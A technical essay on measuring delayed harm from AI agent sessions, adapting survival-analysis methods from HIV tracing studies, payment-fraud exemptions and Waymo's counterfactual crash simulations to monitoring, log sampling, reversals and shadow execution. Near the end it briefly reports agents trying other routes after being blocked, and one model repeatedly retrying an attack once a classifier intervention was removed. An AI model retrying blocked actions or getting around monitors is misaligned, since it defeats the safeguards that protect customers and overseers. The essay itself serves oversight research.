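The Zambian study, *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018), has the strongest design. It began with 165,464 adults at 64 clinics. The researchers selected clinics at random, giving large ones a higher chance of selection, and then selected lost patients at random within each clinic. Health workers reviewed records, telephoned and visited homes, making at least three attempts to trace each patient. Each clinic received its list in random order, 25 names at a time, so the patients already traced would still be a random sample if the work stopped early. Session reviewers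 could work through their logs in random order for the same reason.

Of the lost patients who were traced, 17% had died. The correction also changed the comparison between clinics, because some clinics heard about deaths much more often than others. At one clinic, corrected mortality was 23 times the original figure. A developer comparing harm rates across customers or products could get a similarly misleading comparison if some customers report problems more readily than others.

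In western Kenya, weighting the traced patients raised the mortality estimate much more than tracing alone did. Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues (2008), in *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, analysed the programme whose mortality Egger and colleagues put at 9.5%. Adding the deaths that outreach workers had discovered to the clinic's records without weights raised the estimate only from 1.7% to 2.8%. Weighting the traced patients to represent all the lost patients raised it to between 9.2% and 9.9%. In the invented example, adding the two or three harms from the 2% sample without weights would likewise raise the total only from 576 to about 578.

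The Kenyan programme did not trace a random sample of patients. Outreach workers gave priority to people who had started treatment less than three months earlier, looking for them within 24 hours of a missed appointment. They gave patients who were not on treatment 28 days to return before looking for them. The database did not record why they never looked for some patients. The weights therefore rest on the assumption that the traced patients were typical. Choosing patients at random would have made that assumption unnecessary.

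*Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis* (Henriques, Pujades-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2012) compared six ways of correcting for patients lost to follow-up, using data on 6,727 patients in Malawi. Adding the traced deaths without weights lowered one-year survival by two percentage points. The methods that weighted the traced patients and allowed the proportion of lost patients to change over time lowered it by six points for women and seven for men. Assuming that every lost patient died straight after the last visit gave survival of 82% for women and 72% for men, compared with 85% and 77% after weighting. This worst case was close to the weighted result because the programme had lost only 9% of its patients.

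The same study shows that informative censoring can hide a risk factor. In the uncorrected data, patients who had tuberculosis when they started treatment died only 1.07 times as often as others. After correction, the ratio was between 2.06 and 2.28, because many of the missing deaths were among patients with tuberculosis. A developer studying which tools or tasks lead to delayed harm could miss a dangerous one for the same reason.

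None of these three studies could compare its corrected estimate with the true value. Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, came closer to doing so at a clinic in Uganda. The clinic had 5,633 routine patients and another 559 whom it followed so closely that it lost only 20 of them. The study used mortality in this second group as the standard for judging the corrected estimates.

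| Uganda | Routine patients, uncorrected | Routine patients, corrected (95% interval) | Closely followed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.6% | 11.2% (5.8–21.2%) | 15.6% |
| 2 years | 6.6% | 15.8% (9.9–24.8%) | 17.5% |
| 3 years | 7.4% | 18.5% (12.3–27.2%) | 19.0% |

The correction removed most of the error, especially by the third year. The intervals are wide because only 176 patients represented all 806 lost patients. The closely followed patients were sicker at the start, with 89% in the two most advanced stages of the disease compared with 71% of the routine patients, so part of the agreement may be luck. About half of the deaths among routine patients had no date, so the researchers filled in dates from similar patients. That may be one reason the three-year total fits better than the first-year total.

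### When two ways of checking disagree

How researchers look for outcomes can matter as much as whom they select. Nyakato, Schomaker and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy*, used two methods in southern Africa. In five countries, tracers sent messages, telephoned and visited homes. In the Western Cape province of South Africa, the researchers matched lost patients to provincial electronic health records.

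| | Tracing, five countries | Record linkage, Western Cape |
|---|---|---|
| Lost patients checked | 680 | 1,720 |
| Outcome learned | 462 (68%) | 1,310 (76%) |
| Dead, among lost patients with a known outcome | 13.4% | 3.4% |
| Dead, among patients still in care | 12.6% | 9.4% |

Tracing suggested that lost patients died slightly more often than those in care, while linkage suggested that they died much less often. The populations differed, since the Western Cape group included only children who had started treatment by age 14. But the linked records were also good at finding living patients who had moved to another clinic and bad at finding deaths, because they included only deaths in health facilities.

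Outcome checks for AI sessions can fail in the same way. A search of public code and vulnerability databases easily confirms that the agent's code is still in use, but it misses a theft that the customer kept quiet. Asking the customer may reveal it. If reviewers use only the database search, the estimated harm rate will be too low even if the sample is random and perfectly weighted. The developer could use both methods on a small part of the sample to see how many harms the cheaper database search misses.

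### Selected sessions that reviewers cannot resolve

Even when cases are selected at random, some of their outcomes may remain unknown. In Zambia the tracers learned what had happened to 75% of the patients they looked for, and the share ranged from 54% to 93% between sites. Levis and colleagues point out that people can refuse a telephone interview, and their refusal may be related to the outcome, while a review of existing records doesn't need their cooperation. A developer who keeps the selected logs can always read them, but may still need to ask the customer whether anything went wrong afterwards. A customer that has just had a data breach may have legal reasons not to answer.

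Suppose reviewers resolve only 75% of the 1,900 selected sessions. If whether a session is resolved is unrelated to harm, the analyst can raise the weight from 50 to about 67, and the standard error grows from 75 to about 87. But if customers respond about only half of the harmful sessions, the estimate falls from 690 to 652, and the analyst can't detect the error from the data. Worst-case bounds help little because each of the 475 unresolved sessions represents 50 sessions, which would put the upper bound above 24%.

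A partial remedy is to model which cases get resolved. Nyakato and colleagues estimated the chance that the study selected a lost patient and, separately, the chance that tracers then found that patient, and they weighted by both. This adjusts only for recorded differences, such as time on treatment. Of the patients whom tracers found, 56% had been on treatment for at least a year, compared with 29% of those they did not find.

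Applying Hansen and Hurwitz's idea a second time is more reliable. The developer randomly selects a fifth (95) of the 475 unresolved sessions and puts much more effort into resolving them, perhaps by paying for a security review of the customer's system. Each of these sessions had a $0.02\times 0.2=0.004$ chance of reaching this stage, so it counts as 250 sessions. If all 95 reviews succeed, the estimate is again correct on average, although its standard error rises to about 106. For the same money, a smaller sample with nearly complete answers is usually better than a larger one with gaps.

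### Many sessions from one customer

A large customer may run thousands of sessions on one codebase, and a single attack can make many of them harmful at once. In Zambia, the death rate among new patients also varied widely by clinic, from 3.5 to 7.5 per 100 person-years at the middle half of the clinics and up to 13.4 at the worst.

As in the Zambian design, the developer can draw customers first and then sessions within each customer, so that it has to negotiate access and arrange outcome checks with far fewer organisations. For example, it could draw 95 customers, with chances proportional to their number of unflagged sessions, and then 20 sessions at random from each. A customer with $M$ of the 95,000 unflagged sessions has a $95M/95{,}000$ chance of being drawn, and each of its sessions then has a $20/M$ chance. The product is 2% for every session, whatever the customer's size.

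This is cheaper per session but less precise, because 20 sessions from one customer tell the developer less than 20 sessions from different customers. The variance grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of sessions per customer and $\rho$ here is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions from the same customer, not the ratio of hazards used earlier. With 20 sessions and a correlation of 0.05, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises from 75 to about 104. The analyst has to calculate the error from the differences between customers. The simple variance formula would still give 75.

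Under this scheme, a customer with more than 1,000 unflagged sessions would have a calculated chance of selection above 100%, so the developer should always include that customer. The Census Bureau does much the same with businesses. Thompson and colleagues follow up all of the largest firms instead of subsampling them, because a few large firms often account for most of an industry's total.

### Consent and contact details

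Users whose logs are drawn lose some privacy so that the developer can estimate harm for everyone. If the developer asks them for permission after the draw, the sessions of those who refuse become unresolved. If it asks all customers beforehand and draws only from those who agree, the harm curve describes only them. As with consent to training, those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so weighting those who agree to represent them requires an assumption.

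It is therefore better to include the random draw in the ordinary terms of service and tell users plainly that the developer keeps about one log in 50 for half a year. This is easier to justify than storing everyone's logs for half a year, because the developer still deletes 98% of unflagged logs on day 30. Users who have a right to delete their sessions must keep that right, and the developer should record each deletion so that the analyst knows how much of the sample is missing.

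In the Kenyan HIV programme, outreach workers also prepared for follow-up by filling out a card for every new patient, with contact details and a map to the patient's home. In Uganda, tracers could not look for 400 of the 806 lost patients because the clinic had no contact information for them. Similarly, an AI developer needs a working contact at each customer before a session starts, and an agreement about which questions it may ask later.

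One group can look up outcomes and another can analyse them. In the Western Cape, one staff member who already had permission to see patients' identities did the matching, and the researchers received only de-identified data. A small team at the developer, or at the customer if it keeps its own logs, could do the same for sessions.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

The usual analysis of these studies is a weighted Kaplan-Meier curve. Patients whose outcome the clinic already knows have a weight of one, traced patients have a weight of one divided by their inclusion probability, and the remaining lost patients have a weight of zero. Landsiedel, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Hazard-Based Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Survival in Resampling Designs*, show how much information this discards. A patient who last came to the clinic in month 9 and was not selected for tracing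 contributes nothing to the weighted curve for month 10, even though they certainly survived nine months.

Their estimator fits a model of the monthly risk of death to everything the clinic recorded, predicts the risk for untraced patients, and corrects the predictions using the known inclusion probabilities. This correction makes the estimate approach the truth in large samples even if the model is wrong. In 1,000 simulated studies of 3,000 patients, where one in five lost patients was traced, the estimator's variance was up to 55% lower than that of the weighted Kaplan-Meier curve.

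They also suggest a much simpler change: replacing the known inclusion probability with one estimated from the sample. This corrects for chance differences between the sample and the full set of sessions. Suppose a 2% draw happens to select 2.4% of the long sessions. Weighting these by 1/0.024 instead of 1/0.02 gives long sessions their proper share of the total. In the simulations, this change alone reduced the variance of the weighted curve at the last time point by about 36%.

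Landsiedel, Petersen and van der Laan (2026), in *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling*, use an estimator that treats selection for tracing as one more step in the patient's history, so it doesn't need to weight by the inclusion probability. In simulated studies of 500 patients, its variance was up to 73% lower than that of the weighted curve, and reductions of 30–50% were common. But flexible models can fit the data so closely that the estimated error is too small, and some 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. With *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst fits the model on one part of the data and calculates the error on another, nearly all the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

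The gains for session logs would probably be smaller. A clinic visit proves that the patient is alive, but the reduced record of a deleted session can't rule out that the session has caused harm. Fitting a model also requires events, and the 2% sample contains only two or three later harms from unflagged sessions. Estimating inclusion probabilities within a few broad groups, such as short and long sessions, is a sensible start. The more elaborate methods become worthwhile when a developer has pooled enough sessions to see dozens of late harms.

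### Very rare harms

In about one draw out of ten, the 2% sample in the invented example contains no later harm at all. The estimate is then 576, and the variance formula gives an error of zero, which is obviously wrong. The analyst should calculate an upper limit instead. If each session has a chance $p$ of later harm, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

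$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,900 sessions, the limit is about 0.16%. If the sample shows no harm, there could still be up to about 150 later harms among the unflagged sessions, which would bring the total to 726. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the overall rate is no higher than 0.73%. Without the sample, the upper bound was 95.5%.

A limit of 0.16% is not reassuring for rare but catastrophic harms. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 sessions with complete follow-up and no harm. Pooling a year of monthly samples gives 22,800 sessions and a limit of about 0.013%, provided the agent hasn't changed much during the year. A developer can also raise the inclusion probability for sessions where the agent could do great damage, such as those with access to payment systems or production databases, and follow all of them if there are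 few enough.

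## Reverted actions and which harm is being estimated

Keeping logs for longer reveals only harm that had a chance to happen. Suppose a reviewer flags the upload page from the earlier example and removes it an hour after the agent added it. The developer could keep the session's log for ten years, but no attacker could use the page once it was gone. The developer couldn't learn from the log whether the reviewer prevented a theft or removed a page that nobody would have attacked.

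The developer therefore has to choose an *estimand*, the exact quantity to estimate. *Harm with reversals* is the share of sessions that cause harm by day 180 when staff and classifiers revert actions as usual. *Harm without reversals* is the share that would have caused harm by day 180 if no actions had been reverted.

Suppose the developer immediately reverts the actions of all 5,000 flagged sessions in the invented population of 100,000, and each reversal is fully effective. This prevents the 500 harms from flagged sessions and leaves the 190 from unflagged sessions. The harm rate with reversals is then 0.19%, but the rate without reversals is still 0.69%.

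### Which decisions need which quantity

A company deciding whether to buy the agent, or a developer deciding how many incident staff to hire, needs an estimate of the harm that occurs with reversals in place, because that is the harm people suffer. A developer deciding whether to relax the reversals also needs to know how much harm would occur without them.

Comparing two models also requires estimating harm without reversals. Suppose a new model doubles the harm rate in flagged sessions from 10% to 20%. If the developer still reverts the actions in all flagged sessions, harm with reversals stays at 0.19%, while harm without reversals rises from 0.69% to 1.19%. The developer might discover the difference only when the safeguard failed, as Anthropic's weapons classifiers did for eleven months on its contractor platforms.

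Medicine has the same problem when patients start treatment during a study. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, note that doctors offer treatment to people at high risk, so the outcomes in the data don't show what would have happened without it. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, give the example of QRISK3, which predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Its developers ignored statins that people began taking during follow-up, so its predictions describe a population in which some people get treated. A doctor who read these predictions as untreated risks would prescribe statins to too few patients. Van Geloven and colleagues accept only an estimate of risk without a treatment as the basis for deciding whether to start it.

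The 0.69% estimate of harm without reversals assumes that nothing else would change, including how carefully users check the agent's work. Users who know that the developer reverts dangerous actions may check less carefully. If the developer announced the end of reversals, these users might check more, and harm could then be lower than the estimate.

### Censoring, competing event or treatment

A Kaplan-Meier curve that counts each reversal as the end of follow-up greatly underestimates the harm that would occur without reversals. It removes the 5,000 flagged sessions at time zero, leaving 190 harms among 95,000 sessions, or 0.20%. This would be accurate only if flagged sessions were as risky as unflagged ones, but they are 50 times as risky.

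The Kaplan-Meier estimate is close to harm with reversals only because the developer reverted so few sessions (5%) that removing them barely changes the denominator. If the developer had reverted half of all sessions and the other half had caused 100 harms, harm with reversals would be 0.10%, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate would be 0.20%. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a similar error for liver transplants. Analysts who censored patients at transplantation overestimated deaths on the waiting list because they treated patients who had left the list as if they were still waiting.

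Wen and colleagues define a censoring event as one that makes later outcomes of interest unobservable, so a developer has to choose which harm to estimate (the estimand) before it can tell which events are censoring. If it wants to estimate the harm that occurs with reversals in place, a reversal is not censoring, because staff can keep watching the session and count any harm that still occurs. If it wants to estimate the harm that would have occurred without reversals, a reversal is censoring, because that outcome can never be observed. Deleting the log is censoring in both cases.

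They also distinguish censoring whose absence is part of the question from "nuisance" censoring, which only hinders observation. A reversal is the first kind when the estimand is harm without reversals. Log deletion is a nuisance because we aren't trying to estimate how much harm agents would cause in a world without deletion. Deletion doesn't change the harm, whereas a reversal is supposed to.

| How the analyst treats a reversal | What the analyst estimates | What this requires |
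|---|---|---|
| As part of the product, with follow-up continuing | Harm with reversals | Logs and outcome checks after the reversal |
| As a competing event, with the session kept in the denominator | Harm that occurs before any reversal | The time of each reversal |
| As censoring, with other sessions representing the reverted one | Harm without reversals | Similar sessions that nobody reverted |

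*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) calls the quantities in the last two rows "risk without elimination of competing events" and "risk under elimination of competing events". The choice between them also changes what a difference between two treatments means. Without elimination, the difference includes any effect the treatment has through the competing event. Two models could therefore have different harm rates only because the developer reverts one of them more often.

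In simulations, Wen and colleagues made censoring reduce survival, so that the two estimands differed. The gap was larger when censoring affected about 56% of subjects by the last period than when it affected 28%. A standard method estimated survival without censoring at 39.3% on average, against a true value of 39.2%. But a researcher who wanted survival with the censoring events left in place would have accurately estimated the wrong quantity, an error that Wen and colleagues call *identity slippage*.

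### Partial, late and harmful reversals

Reversals are rarely as clean as in the example. Staff can restore a deleted file but can't make people forget an e-mail. They may also act only after some harm has occurred. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes late reversals. After approving a charge, the company watches for new signs of fraud, such as use of the same card in a confirmed attack elsewhere, and can refund the charge before the cardholder disputes it.

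Reversals can do harm too. Removing an agent's code may also remove a security fix, and restoring a database to yesterday's state may lose today's orders. The table compares four invented cases. In each of them, harm without reversals is 0.69%.

| What happens to flagged sessions (invented example) | Harm with reversals | Kaplan-Meier with reversals as censoring |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, fully effective reversal | 0.19% | 0.20% |
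| Immediate reversal, but one in five harms still occurs | 0.29% | 0.20% |
| The same, and 1% of reversals cause a new harm | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| Fully effective reversal on day 30 | 0.39% | 0.40% |

In the middle two rows, the analyst stops follow-up at reversal and misses everything afterwards. Treating reversal as a competing event would give 0.19% in both rows, which is also too low. Only continued follow-up catches the 100 harms that the reversals fail to prevent and the 50 that they cause. The developer should therefore keep logs of reverted sessions as long as other logs and check their outcomes in the same way.

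### Predicting the missing harm

A developer can estimate the harm that would have occurred without reversals by weighting the sessions that nobody reverted, provided that staff revert only some of the flagged sessions and the records contain everything that influenced their choice. If staff revert every flagged session, positivity fails, and the analyst has to extrapolate from unflagged sessions.

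Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, tested this kind of extrapolation for blocked payments. The method learns how features predict fraud in unblocked transactions, then uses them to predict fraud in the blocked ones. In simulations with a correctly specified prediction model, the estimated fraud rate was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. When the true relationship contained a squared term that the model lacked, the average error was 3.6 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 72% of the time. A developer could not tell which case applied, because blocking hides the outcomes that would reveal the mistake.

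Another approach uses outside evidence about how well the intervention works. Sperrin and colleagues, for example, discuss adjusting medical predictions with treatment effects from sources such as clinical trials. In the invented case where one harm in five still occurs, an analyst who knew that reversals prevent 80% of harm could divide the 100 remaining harms by 0.2 and recover the correct 500. If the analyst believed the figure was 90%, the estimate would be 1,000. The method also fails when reversals prevent all harm, because the analyst would be dividing zero by zero.

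### Letting a random few through

Payment companies solve the problem by deliberately allowing some of the payments they suspect. Manapat, who managed a product group at Stripe, described the company's method in a talk recorded in 2018 (Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*). Suppose a model scores each payment from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 50. The company lets through a random 5% of the payments scoring above 50, waits to see which ones cardholders dispute, and counts each payment it let through as 20.

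In his made-up example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds had scores below 50. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Without the exemptions, the company could not calculate the 89% or the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent.

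Blocking also biases the training data for the next model. Manapat describes a model that performed much worse when the company retrained it a year later with the same features and algorithm. He attributes most of such a decline to the earlier model having removed the obvious frauds from the training data, rather than to fraudsters adapting, as people often assume. A classifier that flags agent actions would have the same problem if its developer retrained it only on sessions that nobody had reverted.

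Other companies do this too. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) at the travel site Booking.com report in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that online businesses commonly approve a fixed percentage of transactions, however suspicious they look. A company learns more by approving a suspected payment than by blocking it, because it sees what happened and also knows what blocking would have prevented.

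For an AI agent, the system would draw a random number when a classifier or reviewer flags a session. With a chance of 5%, it would leave the session's actions in place, and it would record that chance along with the decision it would otherwise have made. In the invented example this exempts about 250 of the 5,000 flagged sessions, of which about 25 cause harm. The estimated harm rate for flagged sessions is 10%, with a standard error of

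$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{250}}\approx 1.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Counting each of the 25 harms as 20 gives 500. Adding the 190 from unflagged sessions gives 690, or 0.69%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. If the reversals are fully effective, the drawback is the 25 harms themselves, which raise the harm rate with reversals from 0.19% to about 0.215%.

| Flagged sessions exempted (invented example) | Sessions | Harms allowed | Standard error of the 10% rate |
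|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 4.2 points |
| 5% | 250 | 25 | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 points |

Manapat recommends varying the chance of exemption with the model's score. Stripe lets through more payments just above the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores. A payment let through with a chance of one in 10,000 has such a large weight that Stripe's first estimates, which covered a rolling 90-day window, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left it.

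He also advises exempting whole payment sessions, because a fraudster whose card fails will often try it again. An agent may also look for another route after someone blocks its first attempt. If the system exempted one action and reverted the next, the outcome would not show what the agent does either when left alone or under full control.

The results also arrive late. Manapat leaves about 60 days for disputes to come in, and a developer measuring harm by day 180 would be looking at sessions half a year old. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when a payment company has enough evidence to let a model approve or block payments without human review. Deng proves that past labels can't guarantee anything about current risk unless the company assumes some limit on how fast risk changes. With such a limit $L$, the allowance is simple:

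$$\text{current risk}\;\le\;\text{average risk in the audited cases}+L\times\text{their average age}$$

If the harm rate in flagged sessions can rise by at most $L$ = 0.01 points a day, 180-day-old evidence needs an allowance of 1.8 points on top of the sampling error. The company has to choose $L$ before looking at the results, and a new model could easily make the rate rise faster than that.

### An accurate flag and a useful reversal

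Random exemption can also show whether reversals help. Suppose 3% of the 4,750 reverted sessions still cause harm, some because the reversal was incomplete and some because of the reversal itself. Since the developer chose the exempted sessions at random, comparing this rate with the 10% in exempted sessions is a randomised trial. Reversals prevent harm in about 7% of flagged sessions, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If 11% of the reverted sessions had caused harm instead, the flags would be just as accurate, but the reversals would probably be useless or harmful.

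Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, work this out for monitors that restart an AI agent when it seems likely to fail. Let $q$ be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, $p$ the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget, $\tau$ the share of failing attempts that trigger the alarm, and $\phi$ the share of successful ones that do. If restarts are independent of the first attempt and monitoring is free, restarting on alarms changes the success rate by

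$$G=(1-q)\,\tau\,p-q\,\phi\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts runs that would have failed but succeed after a restart, and the second counts runs that would have succeeded but fail after a restart. With $q=0.5$, $\tau=0.9$ and $\phi=0.1$, the alarm is right 90% of the time. These restarts lower the success rate by five percentage points if a fresh attempt never succeeds, and raise it by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

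In real agent runs, restarting after 16 model calls, instead of allowing one attempt of 30 calls, seemed to raise one model's success rate by 2.3 points on seven programming tasks, but Jain and Vedam traced the gain to a single failed attempt. The same rule lowered another model's success rate by 42 points. None of the 103 comparisons they checked between restarting and continuing had enough data to establish which was better.

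Stripe also separates prediction from action. Its guide says a risk score doesn't determine what to do about a payment, so the company estimates the expected profit from several interventions, such as blocking the payment or asking the customer for extra authentication. Many US banks have low completion rates for that authentication, so requesting it there may drive away honest customers without reducing fraud. An AI developer could likewise randomise between reverting an action, asking the user to confirm it and leaving it alone.

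### When the price is acceptable

Exempting sessions from reversal makes sense only if the estimated harm rate could change what the developer does. Suppose each harm costs $2,000 to repair and each needless reversal costs $100 in lost work. Fully effective reversals are then worthwhile if more than about 4.8% of flagged sessions would cause harm. The 250 exemptions would cost $50,000 in harm and save $22,500 in needless reversals, for a net cost of $27,500. The 95% interval for the harm rate, roughly 6% to 14%, is above the 4.8% threshold and would justify continuing the reversals. A low enough rate could have justified ending them, so that the developer no longer undid thousands of harmless actions every month.

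The developer gets the information, but other people may suffer the harm. In card payments, cardholders who dispute a fraudulent charge generally get their money back, and the seller bears the loss. Manapat suggests giving the evaluation team a fixed budget for fraud it deliberately lets through, for example $10,000 a month. This limits the total loss but doesn't change who bears it. If the developer of an agent exempts flagged actions, it should compensate those affected and count the payments as a cost of the study.

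Compensation works best when the loss is money and falls on a customer who agreed to the exemptions beforehand. In the upload example, the victims would be the people in the stolen database, who didn't agree to the exemptions and can't get their privacy back. A developer that knowingly lets a flagged action proceed may also be liable for the result. Tocker notes that product or regulatory constraints often rule out such control groups.

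Staff can reduce the harm that exemptions allow by watching exempted sessions and stepping in when harm seems imminent, but this affects the estimate. Suppose they intervene in 25 of the 250 exempted sessions, 15 of which would otherwise have caused harm. Only 10 harms then occur, a rate of 4%. Also counting every intervention as a harm gives 14%. van Geloven and colleagues call this second measure a composite outcome and consider it useful when treatment has very likely prevented an imminent event. The true rate without intervention, 10%, lies between the two figures, and reporting both is better than ignoring the interventions.

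The developer should revert every severe or irreversible action, such as deleting a production database or sending a large payment, because no estimate is worth the risk. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 flagged sessions involve such actions and would cause 300 of the 500 harms if not reverted. Exempting 5% of the other 4,000 from reversal allows only about 10 harms and gives a correct estimate of their 5% harm rate. If the analyst applies that rate to the severe group, the estimate for all sessions is 0.44% instead of 0.69%. Without that assumption, the severe group could contribute anywhere from zero to 1,000 harms, so the overall harm rate without reversals could be anywhere from 0.39% to 1.39%.

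A tiny chance of exemption wouldn't fix this. At one in 1,000, the developer would exempt about one severe session, so the estimate for the group would usually be either zero or 1,000 harms. The developer might also lose a database in the process. Running the reverted action in an isolated copy of its environment avoids that danger, although harm in the copy may differ from harm in the real system.

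## Running reverted actions in an isolated copy

*Shadow execution* means running a reverted action in an isolated copy of its environment to see what it would have done. Unlike random exemption, it leaves the real system untouched, so the developer can use it even for the most dangerous actions. In the upload example, the developer would copy the website from just before the agent changed it, let the agent add the page to the copy, and have a tester attack the copy.

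Shadow execution differs from several familiar techniques that look similar. A dry run lists the changes a command would make, so it would show the new upload page but not what an attacker could do with it. A log replay repeats recorded steps, and there are none after a reversal. A test before release measures how a model behaves on a set of tasks, while shadow execution starts from one action that an agent took in a customer's session. No developer seems to have published a harm rate based on shadow execution of deployed agents' reverted actions, although most of the necessary tools exist.

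### From snapshot to score

1. The system saves the environment just before the action, including files, running programs and the agent's conversation up to that point.
2. It starts a copy from the saved state, with no route to the outside world and with fake credentials in place of real ones.
3. It carries out the action in the copy and lets the agent continue, using the same versions of the model and agent software as the original session.
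4. It simulates the replies of the people and remote services that the agent would have dealt with.
5. It runs the copy for a period fixed in advance, moving the clock forward so that scheduled jobs take place.
6. Reviewers score the result by the same written rule as real harms.

A reviewer may revert an action an hour after it happened, so the system has to save the environment before every consequential action, without knowing which ones someone will revert. Saving now takes little time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a step in a coding task changed on average 12% of a program's memory and about 0.005% of the files. The DeltaBox system saves only the changes, which takes about 11 milliseconds, while the agent waits for the language model. Restoring a state takes about 2 milliseconds. In the same test, two existing systems took around a second to save a state and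 about half a second to restore it.

The files and the agent's memory have to come from the same moment. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If a system restores the infected files but keeps the agent's memory of the scan, the agent may release the malware. In shadow execution this would look like a harm, although the real agent had removed the malware. Wu and colleagues found similar mismatches in 489 of 694 task runs with the agents Hermes and Cline, which save files and conversation separately. They found none with E2B, which saves a whole virtual computer.

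The copy's clock also needs to be set to the date of the original run. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases such as "now" and "current state" whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the saved state. If the developer starts the copy a week later without resetting the clock, the agent may act on the wrong day's orders.

Remote services are harder to copy because the developer usually doesn't control them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *Planarian*, a system that can undo an agent's changes to a remote database by recording the old values. This helps with recovery but not with shadow execution, because the change reaches the live database before it is undone. Planarian can also start a second copy of the agent's local environment. It blocks that copy from using a remote service, to prevent interference with the original, unless the service can create a separate branch of its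 data, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. For most e-mail, payment and calendar services, the developer has to use a simulation.

The copy's isolation needs its own test before the agent starts. A connection left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, could let the rerun action cause the harm that the reversal had prevented.

The agent's conversation must also end before any notice that something blocked the action, because what the agent does after such a notice doesn't show what it would have done without interference. When Anthropic resumed its incident transcripts from the point where a classifier would have stepped in, Claude Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again, while Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

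### Harms that appear in a copy and harms that do not

| Kind of harm | What the copy can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Which records disappear and whether the backups restore them | What the interruption would have cost the customer |
| Broken build | Which programs stop working | Whether a colleague would have noticed before release |
| Leaked credentials | Whether the agent sends a planted fake password to an outside address | Whether anyone would have used it |
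| Security flaw | Whether a tester can exploit it | Whether and when an attacker would have found it |
| Misleading e-mail | The text and the recipients | How the recipients would have reacted |
| Bad purchase or investment | The order and the amount | Later prices, disputes and losses |

Delayed harm mostly falls in the right-hand column. Moving the copy's clock to day 120 triggers scheduled jobs but doesn't bring an attacker to the upload page. Suppose testers can exploit flaws left by 900 of the 5,000 reverted actions in the invented example. If attackers would have exploited one in nine of those flaws within 180 days, the reversals prevented about 100 thefts, not 900. The developer can learn that rate only from flawed code that stayed in use.

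### Waymo's simulated collisions

The closest full-scale precedent comes from Waymo's 2019 tests of self-driving cars around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained operators behind the wheel. When an operator saw danger and took over, nobody knew whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Reverting an action creates the same problem. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated what would have happened without the takeovers during 6.1 million miles of driving.

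For each takeover, Waymo gave its driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before that moment, and simulated the car's path over the next few seconds. It used the software version that had been on the road, because newer software had already been improved using these same events and could have given misleading results. Waymo then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

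An overlap did not necessarily mean a collision, because other people would have reacted to the simulated car. Suppose the software brakes for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and keeps driving. The driver behind didn't actually need to brake, so the recorded car drives straight through the place where the simulated car is slowing down. In such cases Waymo replaced the recorded path with one generated by a model of how people avoid collisions. In the model, a person responds when something violates their expectations, after a reaction time and within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo calibrated the model on real collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for pedestrians, cyclists and heavy trucks.

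The study reports 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. One of the 47 came from a further 65,000 miles driven without an operator. Twenty contacts actually occurred, but Waymo counted two of them as simulated because the operator had taken over shortly before and the simulation gave a worse outcome without the takeover. Of the eight most serious contacts, in which an airbag opened or probably would have, five were simulated. Counting only actual contacts would therefore have missed more than half of the total and most of the serious ones.

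Some results depended heavily on an assumption. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the road at night. Waymo assumed the driver was drunk, drugged or exhausted and would not react, so the simulation showed a collision at 29 miles per hour with the Waymo car already stopped. If Waymo had assumed the driver would swerve in time, the simulation would have shown no collision.

Schwall and colleagues concede that such simulations show only what could have happened. Some simulated collisions might not have occurred in reality, and a distracted driver might have caused others that the simulation missed. The model produced only one reaction to each situation, and they say a range of reactions, each with a probability, could be better. They didn't simulate second impacts after a first collision, and they considered 6.1 million miles far too few to estimate how often severe crashes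 happen.

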